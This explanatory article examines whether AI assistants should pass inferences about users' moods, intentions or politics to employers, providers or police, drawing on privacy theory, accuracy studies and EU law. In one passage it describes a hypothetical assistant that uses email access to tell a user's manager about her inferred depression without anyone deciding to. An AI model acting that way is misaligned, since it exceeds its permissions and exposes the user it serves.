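# Should AI systems report inferences about users' mental states to operators?

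## The parties, the routes and what counts as a report

An AI assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, learns about people from what they tell it and from what it infers. It can often guess from a series of ordinary questions that a user feels low, plans to quit a job or leans towards a political party. The assistant usually belongs to an employer, a school or the company that made the model. People disagree about whether it should pass such inferences to that owner or to the police, and the dispute draws on privacy law, professional ethics and the engineering of the models. Those in favour are mostly concerned about danger to life. Opponents worry about mistaken guesses, and about users who stop asking for help once they know their questions may lead to a report.

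Suppose an employee of a large firm asks the help assistant on the company intranet, over two weeks, how many sick days she has left, whether she can take them one at a time, whether a doctor's note has to name the illness, and whether the health plan pays for counselling. She never mentions her mood. The model could plausibly conclude that she is depressed, and it might be right. The human resources (HR) department might want to know this, and so might her manager, an occupational health nurse, staff at the company that runs the model or, in a bad enough case, the police.

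The employee is invented, but similar assistants are on the market. Microsoft sells an Employee Self-Service Agent whose common uses include managing leave and creating support tickets. HR teams can configure how it responds to sensitive topics, and can have it hand the employee to a live agent or open an HR ticket. Microsoft presents these settings as a way to give trustworthy responses, and a worried employee may well be glad to talk to a person. But the ticket could also include something the assistant inferred about her that she never said.

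### Who is involved, and what passes between them

The user is the person who talks with the assistant, in this case the employee. The operator is the business, school or other body that deploys the assistant and sets its instructions, in this case the employer. The provider is the company that trains and serves the model. A provider that runs its own consumer app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is also the operator. An authority is the police or any other state body.

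An operator instructs the model mainly through a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. The operator's control over the model is limited. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which a model follows OpenAI's rules along with the instructions of developers (roughly, operators) and users.

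A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it makes tool calls, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines as structured outputs that select a tool and supply the values it needs. In the employee's case, the tool might open an HR ticket, and the values would fill in its category, priority level and free-text note. The surrounding software then executes the call. Many interfaces show only the final reply or a short summary of the action, so she may never see what went into the note. The paper also identifies a gap in how software usually grants permissions. An ordinary permission determines whether an assistant may open a ticket, but not which of the information available to the model may go into each field, or for what purpose.

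The conversation also leaves a transcript. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that chatbot conversations are stored on company servers, where automated systems and human reviewers can read them. With a workplace assistant, the employer may also have a copy.

### Stated information, memory and inference

A ticket that mentions depression reports an inference, unlike one that only repeats the employee's questions. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) illustrate this distinction in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* with an example similar to the employee's case. Alice asks a model to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has stated that she has a manager and wants sick leave. She hasn't stated her role at work, how she gets on with her manager, or anything specific about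 her health, but a model can plausibly infer all three from general patterns in how workplaces run and how people write to their bosses.

Monteiro and colleagues place memory between the statement and the inference. A memory is a fragment of what the user said earlier, quoted or paraphrased, that the system has saved for reuse. They describe two steps. The first extracts explicit facts from messages, which current products store as memories, and the second derives from those facts something the user did not say. In an illustration of their software, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, adds that she can send a client handoff tonight, and mentions waking up with a fever again. The software infers from these facts that she may feel work pressure while sick (78% confidence) and that she may have an ongoing health problem, which seems to be based largely on the word "again".

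In practice, an inference can be mistaken for something the user said. If a system saves "user seems depressed" among its memories, a later conversation will start from that sentence as though the user had supplied it. It is still an inference wherever the system stores it, because the user never stated it.

Someone who writes "I have depression and need time off" has chosen to disclose this and knows it is in the conversation, though it can still do harm if it reaches the wrong person. The employee who asked about doctor's notes cannot know what the model inferred from her questions, so she cannot correct it. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of mental health inference from young people's private social media conversations, distinguishes two risks. A system may infer something that the data support but the person did not mean to reveal, or it may attribute a psychological state that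 the data do not warrant. These risks call for different remedies, because better accuracy would reduce unwarranted attributions but make unwanted exposure worse.

### Three kinds of mental state

"Mental state" covers conditions that have little in common except that they are hard to see from outside. An emotion, such as dread or low spirits, is something the user feels, and it may pass within hours. Depression is harder to classify because the word can also mean a medical condition. Concluding that the employee has depression goes beyond reading her mood as low this week and comes close to a diagnosis.

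An intention is a commitment to do something, such as resign, sue or hurt somebody. Later events can confirm or refute it, and a person who learns of it in time can sometimes prevent the act. This is why the argument over telling the police is mostly about intentions. Intervening can also be harmful if the inference is mistaken, since people write about violence in anger or in fiction without planning any.

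A political leaning is a settled tendency to favour some parties, causes or policies over others. It can last for decades, and a model might infer it from many remarks, none openly political. If the employee asked whether she could use a day's leave for a union march, the model would have some evidence of her leaning. Knowing someone's leaning seldom helps protect a life, and states and employers have often used that knowledge against people. An argument that justifies reporting an intention to kill therefore does not apply to political leanings, and it applies only partly to low mood.

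### What counts as a report, and who decides

To report an inference about a user is to pass it to anyone other than that user, by any route. An assistant that softens its tone because the employee seems unhappy, or gently asks her whether she is all right, has used an inference but not reported it. If an HR officer reads the transcript and forms a view, that is the officer's own inference, not a report. Writing "possible depression" in a ticket is a report, even if nobody opens the ticket for a month.

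The definition of a report has to include messages that imply a conclusion without stating it. If a ticket read "please handle gently, consider reduced workload", most HR officers would infer that the employee was struggling. *InferPriv* (2026) observes that details an assistant adds to a message can reveal such unstated attributes, and tests for this with AI assistants that write to third parties on a user's behalf. A separate model plays an honest but curious recipient, which reads only the assistant's message and guesses a sensitive attribute of the user. The test has 950 instances, covering 10 invented people, 10 sensitive attributes and 10 tasks.

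Cheon and colleagues divide the disclosures a company makes without being asked into two kinds, based on who receives them. A referral goes to the police or another authority, while an alert goes to a guardian, a contact the user has chosen, or a crisis service. They separate the two because an alert leads mainly to care, whereas a referral can turn a conversation into an investigative lead or evidence. Answering a warrant is neither, because the state initiates the disclosure.

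An inference can leave the conversation by four routes, and they differ in who takes the decision.

**The operator can instruct the model to report.** The employer writes into the system prompt that the assistant should open a wellbeing ticket whenever an employee seems to be struggling, and summarise why. A handover summary for a live agent would also pass on the inference. The operator has decided in advance what to report for all users, and the model only judges whether a given conversation fits the description. The provider can prohibit such instructions in its terms or train the model to decline them.

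**On the assistant's own initiative.** In the commentary *Whistle Blowing Models*, O'Reilly observes that a model that can send emails or texts, or make phone calls, can take all sorts of unexpected actions. O'Reilly says these usually result from a subtle conflict in the system prompt, for example between respecting privacy and refusing to aid illegal activity. Suppose the employee's assistant has access to company email and writes to her manager, apparently out of concern. No person decided to send the message. The provider trained the model and the operator gave it the email tool, but quite possibly neither foresaw that it would do this.

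**Through the provider's monitoring.** Providers watch for misuse of their models. Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs detection and monitoring to enforce its usage policy, and the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026), presumably most of them for reasons unrelated to anyone's mental state. In the process Cheon and colleagues describe, an automated system flags a conversation, staff read it and decide whether to disclose it, the company passes it to law enforcement, and prosecutors or courts may later use it. The conversation is used first to produce a reply, then to spot danger, and perhaps eventually to punish. Staff make the referral decision using the provider's criteria, and the assistant that held the conversation need not have concluded anything about the user.

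**Through a second model.** An operator that holds the transcripts can run any other model over them and ask which employees seem depressed. Monteiro and colleagues show how little this requires. Their software takes an exported ChatGPT history, extracts factual observations, and generates inferences in six categories, including psychometric traits, relationships and goals. It gives each inference a confidence score and links it to the messages behind it. Users in the study supplied their own histories and controlled the results, but an employer could build something similar without telling anyone. The employer alone would make that decision, and the model that talked with the employee would have no part in it.

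A rule on the assistant's conduct therefore covers only reports the assistant makes on the operator's instructions or on its own initiative. It does not cover monitoring or later analysis, which some critics see as a reason to doubt that the rule is worth having.

### Contextual integrity

Judging a report improper requires an account of what makes sharing information proper. The most common account in this debate is contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, and perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

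*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social setting, such as health care, education or the workplace. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor therefore gives up no privacy, while a priest who repeats a confession violates it. To compare a flow with the norms, one has to specify the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Besides consent, Nissenbaum lists notice, confidentiality, sale and legal requirement as transmission principles, and a judge's warrant is also one.

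Applied to the employee, the scheme gives the following.

| Element | She asks about leave | A ticket goes to the occupational health nurse | The same ticket goes to her manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Employee | Assistant | Assistant |
| Recipient | Assistant | Nurse | Manager |
| Subject | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Type of information | Questions about leave rules | Inference that she is depressed | Inference that she is depressed |
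| Transmission principle | To get an answer | So that someone can offer support | So that someone can offer support |

The last two columns differ in one cell. The ticket may be word for word the same and the motive equally kind, but the nurse is bound by medical confidentiality and the manager decides on promotions. Cheon and colleagues apply a strict general rule that changing even one element creates a different flow, which must be justified anew. An employer's good grounds for sending the ticket to the nurse do not by themselves justify sending it to the manager, still less to the police.

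The step from the first column to the second changes more, including the type of information, and Nissenbaum addresses that step directly. Companies commonly reason that if they hold data legitimately, they may use whatever they can infer from it. Defenders of this view appeal to a right to think and reason, and to the right of owners to enjoy what they own. Her best-known counterexample is the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers accepted that a store knew what they had bought, but people were shocked to discover that it could tell who was pregnant. Nissenbaum holds that the same norms apply to information about pregnancy or heart disease however a company obtains it, and that to argue otherwise is "to confuse what is possible with what is morally defensible". On this view, the employer's right to see questions about sick days does not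 give it a right to a conclusion about depression.

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of settled norms but accepts that a new practice can justify breaching them. The test weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to doctors or stay away, and medicine then fails in its purpose. Employees who learn that the help assistant reports on them may likewise stop asking about leave. The test can also override the individual's interests, as when doctors report cases of infectious disease to public health officials.

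Applying the theory to AI assistants raises two difficulties. First, its five elements don't separately include how information is used. An HR department could receive the inference in order to offer counselling and then consult it when choosing whom to lay off, with no new recipient involved. Nissenbaum reports a colleague's proposal to add use as a further element and is "increasingly persuaded" by it. Second, the theory relies on settled norms, and Cheon and colleagues accept that none yet exist for conversations with AI. They take as their baseline that a conversation serves only to produce replies, which they describe as a normative choice, not an observation about users. Someone who thinks of the help assistant as a branch of the HR office will start from a different baseline, and will find the ticket much easier to defend than someone who thinks of the assistant as a confidant.

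## What an assistant can infer about a user, and how often it is wrong

A ticket flagging an employee as possibly depressed is of little use if she isn't, whether one sees the help assistant as a branch of the HR office or as a confidant. How often such inferences are right varies a good deal between political leaning, emotion and intention. It also depends on what counts as right, since there is no official record of people's moods to check against. Researchers mostly compare a model's guess with what people report about themselves in a survey or clinical questionnaire, and treat the person's answer as the truth. People sometimes misreport, so some of the errors these studies attribute to the model may not be errors.

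### Political leaning

Party preference is fairly easy to check, because many people will name their party. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats from their online writing. Some texts came from 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party. The rest came from about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in one of two partisan forums. The researchers collected these users' recent comments from Reddit forums other than those two. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then read each text, picked a party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

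The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of each group's members that it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing between two equal groups scores about 0.5. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, only somewhat better than guessing. When the researchers pooled many texts by the same person and counted only the model's most confident guesses, it reached 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, even using only texts on non-political topics.

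On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed almost as much about the writer as arguments about politics (0.74 against 0.75), and arguments about science and health revealed only slightly less. Sports, music and fashion revealed less. Words associated with confident guesses included "tax" and "abortion", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". The gain from pooling matters especially for assistants, because one that remembers months of conversations has far more to pool than one that sees a single question about leave.

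These figures probably overstate how accurately a workplace assistant could infer users' politics. Everyone in the study was a Republican or a Democrat and had shown it in public, so the models never had to identify people with no party or no interest in politics. People also express more opinions when arguing on forums than when asking an assistant about sick leave. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used data closer to what an assistant sees. They gave a model the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian users and asked it to predict how each had voted in the 2024 general election. It scored 0.52. The ChatGPT histories revealed more about voting than the same people's Google searches (0.46) or YouTube viewing (0.29). These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's because the countries, answer options and models differ.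 Newer models may do better than those in either study.

### Personality and background

Personality lasts longer than a mood, but some traits are closely related to mental health. People low in emotional stability, for instance, are more prone to worry and low spirits. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small text classifier to place each user in one of three groups on each trait. The classifier beat the baseline in several cases, but not all. For extraversion, it achieved a relative gain of 44% over the baseline on conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were 35%, for example, the classifier would be right about half the time.

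Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a best accuracy of 61%. Results were good for agreeableness and emotional stability but poor for conscientiousness, and accuracy rose with the length of the history. Guessing among three equal groups would be right a third of the time, so 61% is better than chance, but roughly two in five users would still get a wrong label.

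Other tests have produced conflicting results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three language models on 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models had only a limited ability to infer personality. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues) found that seven commercial models' scores of spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries converged with self-reports. It isn't obvious why the results differ, since people were talking about their own lives in both studies.

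An operator can also change how much there is to infer. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) notes that a chatbot, unlike old posts, can draw out information about a user's personality, and tests chatbots under several sets of instructions. An employer could put similar instructions in the system prompt.

Deleting what users say outright about themselves only partly protects them from inference. Zaman and Garimella obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. An openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B, then inferred country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. Always picking the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For country and gender,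 the model typically settled on the right answer within the first 5% of a history.

### Emotion

Psychologists were arguing about whether outsiders can read a person's emotions long before chatbots existed. Paul Ekman held that people everywhere show a few basic emotions on their faces in recognisable ways, while Lisa Feldman Barrett objected that the same feeling looks different from one person and setting to the next. A text assistant has to infer emotion without even seeing the user's face.

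In a recent test under conditions that favoured the model, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional support companion for 14 days. In 1,093 sessions, participants described something that had happened to them and rated their own feelings on a nine-point scale, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated those ratings from the description. Its estimates correlated with the self-reports at 0.67 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was), where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, but at only 0.24 for arousal (how worked up the person was). Even when the researchers reduced arousal to high or low, agreement was only slightly better than chance.

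The model usually detected that people were unhappy, but was often wrong about how unhappy they were. Eight of the 19 participants described this mistake in interviews. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad", and another began to soften her wording so that the system would not exaggerate. Any scheme that reports on users by how severe their unhappiness is would therefore rely on the model's least accurate estimates. Users' complaints wouldn't reveal the problem. Participants' ratings of how well the companion understood them were almost unrelated to the size of its numerical errors, perhaps because they never saw the numbers.

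People may be no better at inferring emotions from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked social media users to label 729 of their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", then had strangers and five language models label the same posts. Measured against the posters' own labels, the models reached an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human readers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for other readers. A manager who guessed at the employee's mood from her questions might well do worse than the assistant.

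Accuracy also seems to depend on how much the speaker cares about the subject. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on outside observers' labels against speakers' own reports. Agreement on valence was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement on activation, which is close to arousal, was about zero. When the content was personally significant to the speaker, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Questions about doctor's notes and leave rules are fairly impersonal, so agreement on valence in the employee's case would probably be closer to 0.3.

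A measurement should also give the same result when repeated. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested this at the research arm of the telecoms company Orange. They split 15 customer service calls into 552 segments and had three models each score every segment four times on measures such as the caller's emotion, engagement and intention. Only 31 of the 213 measures met their criteria for reliability. Some of the unreliable ones became stable after averaging, so a company could still use them to study its calls as a whole. But a ticket about one employee rests on a single score, and with an unstable measure the same conversation might produce a ticket on one run and none on the next. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

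### Depression

How accurately a model infers depression depends heavily on what people came to talk about. The usual measure of depression is the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), on which people rate their own recent symptoms. A score of 10 is the threshold for moderate depression, though it is not a diagnosis.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) matched the depression questionnaire scores of 766 people to 187,093 of their everyday ChatGPT conversations. People who scored at or above the questionnaire's threshold talked more about mental health, used words such as "I" more, and did more of their chatting late at night. Yet the best classifier built on language alone had an AUROC of only 0.59, meaning that it gave a random person above the threshold a higher score than a random person below it 59% of the time, compared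 with 50% by chance. Of the people it flagged, 34% were above the threshold, compared with 25% of all participants, and it missed half of the people above the threshold. The researchers call this too weak for screening. Their classifier relied on counts of word types, and a language model that uses the meaning of the text might do better. But only about 4% of the conversations concerned mental health, so even a better model would have little evidence to use.

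Conversations in a mental health app give a model much more to work with. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), Tieleman, Bell and colleagues at Slingshot AI trained a model to predict questionnaire scores from a user's first week of conversation on Ash, an app in which people discuss their mood, sleep and daily functioning. On 422 new users, the model reached 0.88 on the same measure. It flagged 92% of those above the threshold, but also 36% of those below it.

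About four in five of these users were above the threshold, and training on such a group had biased the model toward high ratings. Of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms, it placed one in the right band and rated the other 28 as worse. An automated check found that transcripts contradicted the questionnaire in a third of the minimal cases, so some of those 28 may have understated their symptoms. Even so, a model trained on people seeking help is likely to overestimate depression in an office where most people are well.

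Good results from clinical interviews carry over even less to conversations with an assistant. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026), a model predicted scores on a 24-point version of the questionnaire with an average error of 2.91 points, but it used transcripts in which an interviewer had asked about the person's life. Tieleman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many models tested on the same collection were accurate because they relied on the interviewer's scripted questions, not the answers.

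Trained people make mistakes with the same material. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared 10 language models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated psychiatric interviews. The best models got 72% of the items right, better than most of the clinicians, even though the clinicians had full video and the models had only transcripts. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while models more often answered that they couldn't judge from the transcript. That caution would be valuable in a workplace assistant, but an operator may well remove it by instructing the model to flag anyone who "seems to be struggling".

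Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones in studying what an assistant can infer. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 chats in which one model played a user with a known profile. When another model inferred something from a chat, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. But the simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of chats, while clients in real counselling sessions did so in 27%.

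### Wish, fantasy, plan and preparation

Intentions are hard to infer more because of the text than because of the reader. A person may wish someone harm without thinking of causing it. Someone who fantasizes about harm also imagines the scene, perhaps with pleasure or horror, but hasn't decided to act. A plan includes a decision to act and at least some details of how, when and where. Preparation means taking steps that the plan requires, such as buying something or watching a building.

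People can write the same sentence whether they are venting, wishing for something or planning it. If an employee writes that she could murder her manager, it is probably a figure of speech, possibly a wish, and just conceivably a plan. If she then asks for a short story in which an office worker poisons the boss, she may be fantasising or may only want the story. If she asks when the building empties on Fridays, she might be planning something or hoping to work in peace. Preparation mostly happens outside the conversation, where the model has no access to it. Someone with a serious plan also has a reason to keep quiet that someone who is merely furious does not.

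The same applies to suicide, where a wish not to wake up tomorrow is much more common than a plan to die. Clinicians tell the two apart by asking, and an assistant can also ask without reporting anything to anyone. In the study by Quan and colleagues, 14 of the 19 participants said that follow-up questions helped the system understand them correctly.

Early attempts to detect violent intent from vocabulary show how much innocent text shares the language of threats. *The Grievance Dictionary* scores texts on themes that professional threat assessors look for. Its scores distinguished writing by lone-actor terrorists from neutral writing, but ordinary people's stream-of-consciousness essays scored higher than abusive messages on desperation, fixation and frustration. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* searched extremists' chats for linguistic markers of violence and produced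 a very high rate of false positives, such as conversations about real animals flagged as dehumanising language.

A modern language model would not confuse a reference to a dog with an insult. But some messages in the extremism study were ambiguous even to human readers, such as one in which the writer claimed to be "fighting for what I believe is right". That could mean a brawl or a letter to a newspaper, and a better model would have no more information to tell which.

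Labelling what users say is more feasible. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a label for messages in which a user expresses violent thoughts. In a check on 20 messages, 8 of the 10 with that label were labelled correctly. A subtler label, for messages in which the chatbot endorses the user's violent feelings, was correct for only 3 of 10. These samples are tiny, and they test whether someone expressed a thought, not whether that person went on to act.

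### When almost nobody has a plan

Even a very good detector can be wrong most of the times it flags someone, if it is looking for something rare. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 users have a real plan to hurt somebody. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of those 100. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 users, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 flags is correct.

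A second review can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose a reviewer as accurate as the detector examines every flag, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's. The reviewer confirms 90% of the 90 true flags, leaving 81, and wrongly confirms 1% of the 9,999 false ones, leaving about 100. Now 45% of the remaining flags are right, but the process misses 19 planners instead of 10.

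| Stage (invented figures) | Users with a real plan | Users without one | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by an independent second review | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Confirmed by a review that clears only 90% of false flags | 81 | about 1,000 | 7% |

The improvement depends almost entirely on the reviewer's mistakes being independent of the detector's, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. The reviewer reads the same transcript, so both may take the same joke seriously. A person who knows that the system has flagged a conversation will probably read it with more suspicion. If the reviewer is another language model, it has probably learned from much the same text. Li and colleagues found that language models agreed with one another about the emotions in a post more than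 human readers did, even though all of them were often wrong about what the author felt. The last row of the table shows the result if shared mistakes mean the reviewer clears only 90% of the false flags. Independent evidence would have to come from outside the conversation, for example from the user's family or workplace, and collecting it could reveal to them what the system has inferred about the user.

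Real predictors are weaker than the one in the invented example. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* covers 53 studies of machine learning in general, not of chatbots. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. A true case was at most about 10 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else, compared with 90 times in the invented example. The review estimates that, at a ratio of 10, 0.1% of flags would be right in low-prevalence populations and about 17% in medium-prevalence ones.

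Defenders of detection can fairly reply that a flag is still informative. In the invented example, a flagged user has about a 1 in 112 chance of having a real plan, compared with 1 in 10,000 for users overall. That may be reason enough to show the user a helpline number, which does very little harm to someone wrongly flagged. Sending police to visit all 10,089 flagged people would need a stronger justification.

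Flags for common conditions are more often right, but most can still be wrong. Suppose that 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees are above the depression threshold, and that a model performs as well there as the one built for Ash did on Ash's users. It would flag 92 of those 100, along with 324 of the other 900, so about 22% of the wellbeing tickets would be right. A stricter cutoff for flagging would reduce the false flags, but the model would then miss more of the people who are unwell.

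### Who gets misread

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model correctly identified 89% of men but only 50% of women, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It correctly placed 95% of Indian users but only 53% of Pakistani ones. The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and up-to-date interests with youth. These assumptions would lead it to misjudge the gender and nationality of a Pakistani woman who writes software in fluent English.

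Inferences about mental health can fail in the same way as those demographic guesses. Tieleman and colleagues cite an earlier model that predicted depression scores from Facebook posts. Its developers trained it on White participants, and its predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.39 for other White participants and 0.13 for Black participants. An employer using such a model on a racially mixed workforce would get nearly worthless results for some of its staff and could not tell from the tickets that this was happening.

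Telling the model more about the user doesn't seem to solve this. When Li and colleagues added the author's demographic details to the prompt, the models read emotions only marginally better. An operator would have to collect more personal data about everyone to gain very little accuracy.

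## How privacy law treats inferred data

If the help assistant wrongly marks an employee as depressed, she might want to see the ticket, correct it and keep it from her manager. How much the law helps her depends on where she works. In the European Union, she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, to a lesser extent, the newer AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal law. Most broad state privacy laws exclude employees, but California's covers them.

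### When an inference counts as personal data

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The questions the employee typed clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a conclusion that software drew from those questions also qualifies, and the EU's highest court has given two answers that are hard to reconcile.

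The first came from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands wanted to see the "minute" in their files, an internal memo in which a case officer sets out the applicant's details and analyses whether the applicant meets the legal conditions. The judges held that the details, such as name, religion and ethnicity, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not, because they saw it as information about how the authority had applied the law. They added that an applicant could not check the analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, unlike a date of birth.

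Three years later, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the same court took a broader view. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The judges held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. They reasoned that personal data includes opinions and assessments if the content, purpose or effect of the information links it to a particular person.

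A ticket that reads "possible depression" is much closer to the examiner's comment than to the Dutch legal analysis. It describes the employee, is meant to get somebody to act, and may affect how her manager treats her. If the ticket reads only "meets the criteria for a wellbeing referral", the employer could cite *YS* and argue that it had applied a policy to her situation, as the case officer had applied the law. A court would probably reject this argument, since anyone who knows the criteria can tell what the assistant concluded.

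*EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. The Board passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice held that a personal opinion is always closely linked to the person who expresses it, so no further test is needed to show that it relates to that person. It also held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Rethinking Personal Data* that the court gave the concept the same meaning under the GDPR.

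If an employer removes names from its transcripts and sends them to an outside firm for analysis, the firm might hold no personal data. But the judges assessed the duty to inform people from the viewpoint of whoever collected the data, at the time of collection. The employer would therefore have to tell its staff about the firm before sending anything, even if the firm could never identify them.

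In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the person. European data protection authorities objected. The change would make little difference to reports inside a workplace, because an employer knows who its employees are.

### The right to reasonable inferences

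Even when an inference is personal data, people have weaker rights over it than over the facts behind it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt describe inferences as "economy class" personal data. They argue that European judges have largely limited data protection law to whether a company obtained its input data lawfully and whether those data are correct. People who object to how the company then evaluated them must rely on other laws, such as employment law. The employee could insist that the system record her sick days correctly, but she might still have little means of contesting its inference from them that she is depressed.

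Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right to close this gap. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could afterwards challenge inferences that failed these tests.

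The employer in this example would have trouble with all three, most obviously reliability. The classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested, for instance, was wrong about most of the ChatGPT users it flagged. An employer might do better with a stronger model, but to show that, it would have to produce reliability figures, and nobody can currently require it to do so merely because it drew the inference.

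Some of the criticism is now out of date. Wachter complained in *Data protection in the age of Big Data* that judges gave data the extra protection for sensitive data only if a company intended to infer something sensitive and had a reliable source for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both conditions in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Later that year, in *SCHUFA*, it held that a credit agency that calculates a score is itself making an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a person subject to such a decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the claim.

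*SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* extend the law's coverage of inferences, but only where a decision is automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. A manager who reads a ticket, thinks it over and then gives the employee less interesting work has probably not made an automated decision, so Wachter and Mittelstadt's complaint still applies to such cases.

Another objection is that people form views of one another all the time, and a free society doesn't require them to justify each one. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose would have to be balanced against freedom of expression, the freedom to conduct a business, and trade secrets. The objection is stronger for a colleague who notices that an employee looks tired than for a company that uses software to analyze every question its staff ask.

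A more practical doubt is that the company would write the justification itself, and the GDPR already requires companies to assess the impact of risky processing before they begin it. A second document may achieve little if no regulator reads it. However, the proposal would let the person concerned contest the inference, which an impact assessment does not.

### Who has to answer for the inference

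The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. A processor handles data for the controller and may act only on the controller's instructions. When an employer deploys a provider's model as a help assistant, the employer is normally the controller and the provider its processor. If the assistant opens wellbeing tickets because of an instruction in the system prompt, the employer is responsible for them.

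The provider becomes a controller for anything it does for its own purposes. If its staff search conversations for misuse and decide to contact the police, they are no longer following the employer's instructions. A provider that runs its own consumer app is the controller from the start. It is less clear who the controller is when an assistant emails a manager on its own initiative, because neither the provider nor the employer chose that purpose. The employer would have difficulty avoiding responsibility, since it gave the assistant access to email and a model cannot be a controller because it is not a legal person.

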